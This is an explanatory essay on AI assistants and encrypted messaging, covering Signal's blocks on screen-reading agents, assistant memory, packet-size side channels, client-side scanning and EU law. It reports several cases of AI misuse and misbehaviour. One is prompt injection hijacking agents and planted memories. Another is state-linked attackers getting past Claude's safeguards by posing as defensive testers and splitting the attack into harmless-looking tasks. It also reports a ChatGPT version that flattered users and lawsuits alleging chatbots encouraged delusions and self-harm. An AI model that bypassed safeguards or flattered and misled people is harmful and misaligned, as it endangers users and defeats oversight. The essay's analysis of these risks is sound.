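An agent that acts for people also needs information from their apps. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping after following the family group chat to learn who wanted what. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, replied that Copilot would need access to her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, plus the ability to write to her siblings in her name. She said this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

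"Backdoor" normally means secret access for an outsider, whereas people who install a shopping agent give it access themselves. But they may have little idea how much it reads, and the siblings haven't agreed to anything. The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports that Whittaker has also warned that outsiders could hijack such an agent if it has full control of the device. Prompt injection is one way they could do this.

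Signal first acted against this kind of access in May 2025, in response to Microsoft's Recall feature, which takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the pictures in a searchable database. jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, complained that Microsoft gave app developers no proper way to opt out, even though Recall excluded private browser windows by default. Signal therefore marked its Windows app as copyrighted video, so screenshots of it come out blank. The workaround can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor eyesight, so users can turn it off after a warning.

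On 20 November 2026, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced similar protection against the assistants that Apple and Google have built into their phones. Signal now prevents screenshots on iOS 27. On Android, it prevents them when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), written for EFF, points out that the block is on by default.

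Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent might still find Signal's data in the device's files, and Signal can't yet offer the protection on Macs. Signal's developers spent months investigating how the assistants access app data because the documentation was poor. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to publish better documentation and give developers a simple way to exclude their apps from every kind of AI access. It considers confidential computing only a partial answer because the company that makes the operating system would still decide how much privacy people get.

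Whittaker also wants protection from other companies' agents, such as Meta's Muse. Many of these agents rely on accessibility permissions, which exist to help people with disabilities use apps. Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, has built elaborate servers to avoid reading chats, but it also offers an agent that Signal wants to keep out of them.

Microsoft has responded publicly by setting limits on agents. Its *Preparing for what's next* (2025) promises them separate accounts, minimal permissions and a contained workspace whose activity can be audited. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) found that the documentation implied the experimental agents would automatically get access to a person's documents, pictures and downloads once turned on. After the site asked about this, Microsoft said it was adding a separate consent step. Microsoft's *Strengthening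 Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (February 2026) added that users would be able to review and change their choices later.

Apple and Google are talking to Signal about how their assistants should treat privacy-sensitive apps, and Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic". Her post also links to an October EFF announcement that people can now exclude apps from Siri AI.

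These answers mostly leave the choice to the device's owner. Signal wants the app's developer to be able to block agents too, which would protect the other people in a chat. If Ben lets an agent read his screen, it can read Amina's messages, however she has set up her own phone. A developer's block would cover both of them by default. It would also stop Ben from using an assistant he may badly need, for instance if he can't see well, so any good solution has to include an exception for accessibility tools.

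Unlike WhatsApp's translation model, an AI agent with access to every app and the internet fits badly with end-to-end encryption, even if it also runs on the phone. As jlund points out, a local model with the right permissions could scan a person's files and build a profile for advertisers.

### An assistant with a memory

Private Processing keeps nothing after a request, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation each time. This is enough for a chat from the same morning. But people will also want an assistant to remember facts for years, such as an allergy to penicillin, and those facts have to be stored somewhere between requests.

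| Where the notes are | Who has the key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone | The user | Losing the phone without a backup, or spyware on it |
| On a server, encrypted for the user, as with Confer's chat history | The user | A lost key locks the notes for good, and a stolen one opens them all |
| On a server, readable by the provider | The provider | Hackers, court orders, staff and future owners |

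The first two are much better for privacy, but neither can offer the forward secrecy of WhatsApp's messages, because a memory needs a key that still works next year. At one screenshot every five seconds, Recall could accumulate 5,760 in an eight-hour working day.

A protected server doesn't need all of a user's notes to answer a question. If Carla's phone stores 300 notes and her question concerns four, a small model on the phone could choose those four and send only them. An attacker who had compromised the server would then see four notes instead of 300. The small model would sometimes choose the wrong notes, which would make the answer worse.

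Deletion is harder when an assistant keeps notes. Suppose Amina sets her messages to disappear after a week, and Carla's assistant makes a note that Amina tested positive. The message disappears from both phones, but the note stays. To respect Amina's setting, the assistant would have to record which message each note came from and delete the two together. That gets difficult once it has combined several people's messages into one note. The assistant also can't delete what a hotel or clinic has already received.

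Memory also weakens one of the remedies in Meta's Rule of Two. The rule applies to a single session, so one remedy is for the agent to start a new session with nothing left over from the last. But if the agent saves notes, text that a stranger planted in March could come back in June, when the agent has access to Carla's bank account. The notes would need labels showing whether they came from Carla or from somebody else.

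### What the size of an encrypted reply reveals

Even an assistant that never searches, acts or remembers has to send its answer to the phone. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not their length:

```
size of encrypted packet = size of text + a constant
```

A longer word in an assistant's reply makes a bigger packet, and someone watching the connection can record the size of each packet and the pauses between packets. In 2024, Roy Weiss and two colleagues used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

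In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether programs could recognise just one topic from encrypted replies alone. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained programs to pick out the money-laundering questions. They scored the programs on how many of the target chats they found and how many of their alarms were correct, with 100% as a perfect result. For 17 of the 28 models the best program scored above 97%, and the lowest score was 71%.

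The researchers also considered a case in which only about one chat in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target chats with no false alarms. This figure matters most for mass surveillance, but it also has the weakest support. A program that raised no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions could still raise one for every 4,000 or so chats in real use. Among 50,000 unrelated chats and five real targets, it might find one target and wrongly flag a dozen innocent people. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection cautiously. But a government that already suspects someone can look for a pattern across many of that person's chats, and it may not care much about false alarms.

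OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or tested three kinds of defence on versions of a model that was particularly hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | A less smooth display |
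| Mixing in fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending several tokens together worked much better for most of the other models. The researchers thought the random text had probably made the attack impractical for now, although better methods could change that.

A newer experiment suggests that the problem extends to agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of request, such as a summary or a piece of code, 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six types. When groups of agents worked together on one of ten kinds of task, the researchers identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and even a single agent's traffic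 gave some indication of it.

The conditions favoured an attacker. The researchers ran small open models on their own server, and their program only had to choose from a list of answers it had already seen. Telling a summary from computer code is also easier than telling one illness from another.

None of these experiments tested Private Processing, but when the 2025 audit ended, an eavesdropper on Carla's home network could still see the length of its answers. WhatsApp could wait until an answer is complete and pad it to a standard size, say 4,000 bytes, so that shorter answers all look alike. At 50 tokens a second, Carla would then wait six seconds for a 300-token answer instead of watching it appear. The delay would be a minor drawback for a summary, but people would notice it in a long conversation.

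## What a provider that cannot read gives up

Suppose a newcomer to the patients' group privately messages several members, offering each a miracle cure for a $500 deposit. WhatsApp's servers carry the offer but can't read it, so the company can't search for it and block it the way an email provider might. WhatsApp has to rely on reports from the recipients and on the newcomer's account activity.

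### Catching abuse without reading the chats

If Amina reports the newcomer, her app sends WhatsApp the last five messages from that account, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. Guiding Tech's *What happens when you report someone on WhatsApp* adds that the company gets the ID of the user or group and the time and type of each message. This doesn't break the encryption, because Amina can already read the messages and chooses to pass them on.

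WhatsApp can identify spammers by how their accounts behave, even if nobody complains. In a 2019 paper on bulk messaging, it gave the example of a five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. Such an account almost certainly belongs to a spammer, whatever the messages contain. The company can also check profile photos and group names, which are not end-to-end encrypted. Some limits work without giving the server any information. The app keeps track of how often people have forwarded a message, and since April 2020 it has let users send a heavily forwarded one to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp said this cut the spread of such messages by 70%.

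WhatsApp banned 4,429,500 Indian accounts in October 2026, including 1,052,700 (24%) before any user reported them, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026). Worldwide, WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scammers in the first half of 2025, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. Many belonged to scam centres in South East Asia that often used forced labour.

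These numbers measure how much WhatsApp does against abuse but not how much abuse remains, because the company can't take a random sample of messages and count the scams. The Indian figures also suggest that it depends heavily on reports, which arrive only after somebody has received the message. Two people who exchange images of child abuse won't report each other. WhatsApp tells users who come across such material to contact the American clearing house for these cases and says they can also report the sender, but both steps require someone who sees the material and objects to it.

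Judging accounts by their behaviour leads to mistakes that are hard to contest, because a person whose activity merely looked suspicious has no particular message to dispute. On 3 August 2026 WhatsApp locked some people out of their accounts, typically for 24 hours. It told them it was checking their "account activity and device info", according to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026). The company acknowledged that it can make mistakes but did not say what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026).

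Indian users filed 15,328 appeals against bans through WhatsApp's complaints process in October. The company acted on 571 complaints of all kinds, so even if all of them led to restored accounts, fewer than 4% of the appeals succeeded.

### Scanning on the phone

Some governments and child protection groups want apps to look for abuse material on the user's device, before encrypting a message or after decrypting one. This is called client-side scanning. The simplest kind compares pictures with a list of known images, using fingerprints that change little when somebody resizes or crops a picture.

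A simple fingerprint could divide a picture into eight squares and record 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A known image might give 10110010 and a slightly cropped copy 10110011, which differs in one place. An unrelated picture would differ in about four. Real fingerprints are longer and more sophisticated, but a scanner still needs a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match.

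Apple announced such a scanner in August 2021, for photos that people uploaded to iCloud. It would have worked like this:

1. Child protection organisations in at least two countries supply fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple puts them on every iPhone in a disguised form.
2. The phone compares each photo with the list before uploading it, and attaches an encrypted result that neither the phone's owner nor Apple can read.
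3. If about 30 photos in one account match, Apple can open the results for those photos.
4. An employee checks the matches and, if they are correct, reports the account.

The threshold of 30 matches was meant to prevent false accusations. If the scanner wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match. That would flag far too many people if one match were enough, but the chance of 30 independent false matches is negligible. Errors aren't independent, however, if somebody causes them deliberately. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the researchers had used an earlier version of the fingerprinting software and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures.

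Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. It kept a different feature, Communication Safety, which detects nude pictures on children's devices and blurs them. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a reader who says this feature's purpose is to protect children from nudity, while European scanning plans are meant to catch adults who share abuse material. It matters just as much that Communication Safety warns the child and sends Apple nothing, whereas the abandoned scanner would have reported people to the company.

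One reason to scan for images of child sexual abuse is that the children in them can suffer again each time somebody shares them. Matches can also lead police to victims who are still being abused. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* cites European Commission figures showing that reports of newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold. Better detection can also raise the number of reports, but increases this large are hard to dismiss. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern when Europe's legal basis for voluntary scanning was about to expire in March 2026.

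*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a paper by security researchers, argues that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception on everyone's device. Eleven of its fourteen authors also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, the paper against spare keys for the police. The scanning software can search for whatever is on its list, and users can't check that list because its fingerprints are disguised. A government could demand that a company add political images to the list. Offenders could study the scanner on their own phones to learn how to avoid it.

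New images and grooming are harder still, because there is nothing to match them against and a model has to judge them. If people sent four billion photos a day and the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have to look at four million innocent photos a day.

For known images, a threshold like Apple's handles errors well, but it doesn't solve the problem of who controls the list. Scanning also conflicts with Knodel and colleagues' strict definition of end-to-end encryption, because a report that a photo matched the list reveals something about the message to an outsider.

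### Where European law stands

The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the original draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages, which the European Parliament rejected, as did the member states after years of negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law.

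At least nine governments and Parliament still disagree about unencrypted services. The governments want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with a judge's approval.

An interim EU law allows providers to scan messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse. The previous version expired on 3 April 2026, and its July replacement runs until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, which examines a message before the phone encrypts it. For services the law does cover, a person must confirm suspected grooming or new abuse images before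 the provider reports them.

*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU in early December to give up indiscriminate scanning. The talks on 8 December failed, the seventh round without a result according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, blames the governments. He says they rejected Parliament's offer to keep the interim law until 2028 and adopt the uncontroversial parts of the new one (*Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal*, 2026).

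WhatsApp therefore doesn't have to scan personal chats in Europe, and the current talks are unlikely to change that. But the dispute is about messages between people, and a chat with Meta AI is between a person and an AI.

### When the provider's system writes the answers

WhatsApp would only carry the message if the newcomer sold Amina a false cure, but Meta's own system would write the answer if Carla asked Meta AI about a medicine and got a dangerous dose. American law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but whether it protects them for what their models write is much less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death.

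AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than messaging companies to watch what happens on their services, and most of them can read the text. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told the model they were doing defensive testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, so a filter that checked one request at a time could easily have missed the attacks. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

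A company that can read its users' chats may still fail to act well on them. In February 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account the previous June for content about violence. Its monitoring had caught the content, but staff considered telling the police and decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold.

Companies also use conversations to find faults in their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, although automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had to analyse the conversations to make that estimate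 and to check how ChatGPT responded to those people.

### What Meta can do inside the protected machine

Private Processing can still stop some harm as it happens. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Inside the protected machine, a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, can detect signs of an overdose in Carla's question, and the assistant can then tell her to call an ambulance. Quartz reports that when Incognito Chat launched, Cathcart described built-in limits under which the assistant declines or redirects certain questions.

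Meta says it can't observe the classifiers' results. This makes the classifiers more like Apple's Communication Safety than the scanner Apple abandoned, because they can change what the user sees without revealing anything to the company.

A provider that can't read requests can't follow up when its model refuses one. If someone asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, Meta can't warn anyone or close the account. The same person can rephrase the question in a new chat, and the machine will have no record of the first attempt. Meta can't link the two requests because the credentials are anonymous.

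| Can the provider... | Message to Ben | Ordinary AI chat | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop harmful text as somebody writes it? | No | Yes | Yes, inside the protected machine |
| Close an account because of what it does? | Yes, from reports and metadata | Yes | Not for what the user asks |
| Connect suspicious requests from several accounts? | Only through metadata | Yes | Not by design |
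| Give a court the text? | Only messages that users reported | Yes | No |

For now, the loss is smaller than it may appear from the table. The attackers that Anthropic caught needed a model that could write and run code for hours, but Incognito Chat launched as a text-only assistant for answering questions. If Meta put a capable agent behind the same protections, it would have to rely almost entirely on the model's refusals to prevent a similar campaign.

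Meta can test those refusals with invented conversations, and outside researchers can send the assistant test questions. But test designers don't anticipate everything real users do, as OpenAI found with its flattering model. Outside researchers also can't inspect the classifiers, which Meta keeps private like its other models.

### When advice does harm and nobody has a record

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people. To prove claims like these, a state has to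 show what the chatbot wrote to particular people, and ideally what the company knew about it.

An earlier private lawsuit shows how much can depend on chat records, since both sides relied on the same conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

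If Carla followed dangerous advice from an Incognito Chat, her family might have no record of it to show a court. When the feature launched, no court had tested how the system would stand up to a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. The design that keeps Carla's chats private also shields Meta from evidence against its model, but Meta couldn't defend itself by showing that the assistant had told her to see a doctor.

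Cathcart's answer about built-in limits addresses prevention. Prevention is very valuable if the limits work, but it doesn't help anyone the limits failed to protect. Outsiders also have to rely on Meta's account of how often that happens.

### Records that the user controls

The optional Private Processing reports could fill part of this gap. But a family can't turn them on after a death, and the reports leave out messages no longer on the phone, so they work poorly for chats designed to disappear.

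Even a complete report might not convince a court. As Meta describes the file, its signatures cover the software but not the conversation. Carla could edit the answer before handing over the file, and Meta could accuse her of doing so even if she hadn't. The protected machine could prevent this by signing each exchange with the session's private key, whose public half the attestation already vouches for:

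```
receipt = signature(session private key, hash(question, answer, time))
```

Only the phone would store the receipt. If Carla later published the conversation, anyone could check that the approved software had produced that answer, and Meta would learn nothing before then. The receipt would not prove who typed the question, but it would make a stolen conversation more damaging because its owner could no longer plausibly call it a forgery. Knodel and colleagues list this kind of deniability among the properties people expect from encrypted messengers, so users should be able to refuse receipts.

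Voluntary reports are simpler. Carla could send Meta a bad answer the way Amina reports a message, and the app could suggest that she do so. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) describes a similar Messenger feature for scams. When a chat with a new contact looks suspicious, Messenger can ask users whether they want to share recent messages with an AI for analysis. Reporting works when people suspect that something is wrong, but someone who wanted help with a crime won't report the assistant for giving it, and neither will someone whom the assistant has drawn into a delusion.

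### Counting chats without seeing them

A provider that can read chats can also learn about its users as a group. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations and sort them into clusters, and hides clusters with too few people. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. But Clio works on chats that Anthropic stores and can read.

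Google moved a similar analysis into protected hardware in 2025, starting with its Recorder app. A model inside a trusted execution environment sorts recordings by topic, and only totals with added randomness come out. Meta could count unsafe answers in the same way:

```
published count = true count + random noise
```

Suppose the classifiers flag 1,200 of a million answers in one week and 6,000 of a million in the next, after an update to the model. Adding random noise of about 15 in either direction to each total would hide whether any one chat was flagged but leave the increase visible. Meta could withdraw the update without reading any conversations, and publish the totals so that outsiders could see the problem too.

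Meta would first have to relax its rule that nobody outside can observe the classifiers' results. It would also need to limit how much each person adds to the total, or a user with 500 flagged chats would stand out from the noise. Anonymous requests make it hard for Meta's servers to link those chats to one user, but Carla's phone could enforce the limit if the servers trusted the app.

Counts also include only what the classifiers were trained to detect, so they miss any other kind of bad advice a model gives. And because the noise hides any single chat, the provider can use a count to find a fault that affects thousands of people but cannot identify one person who needs urgent help.
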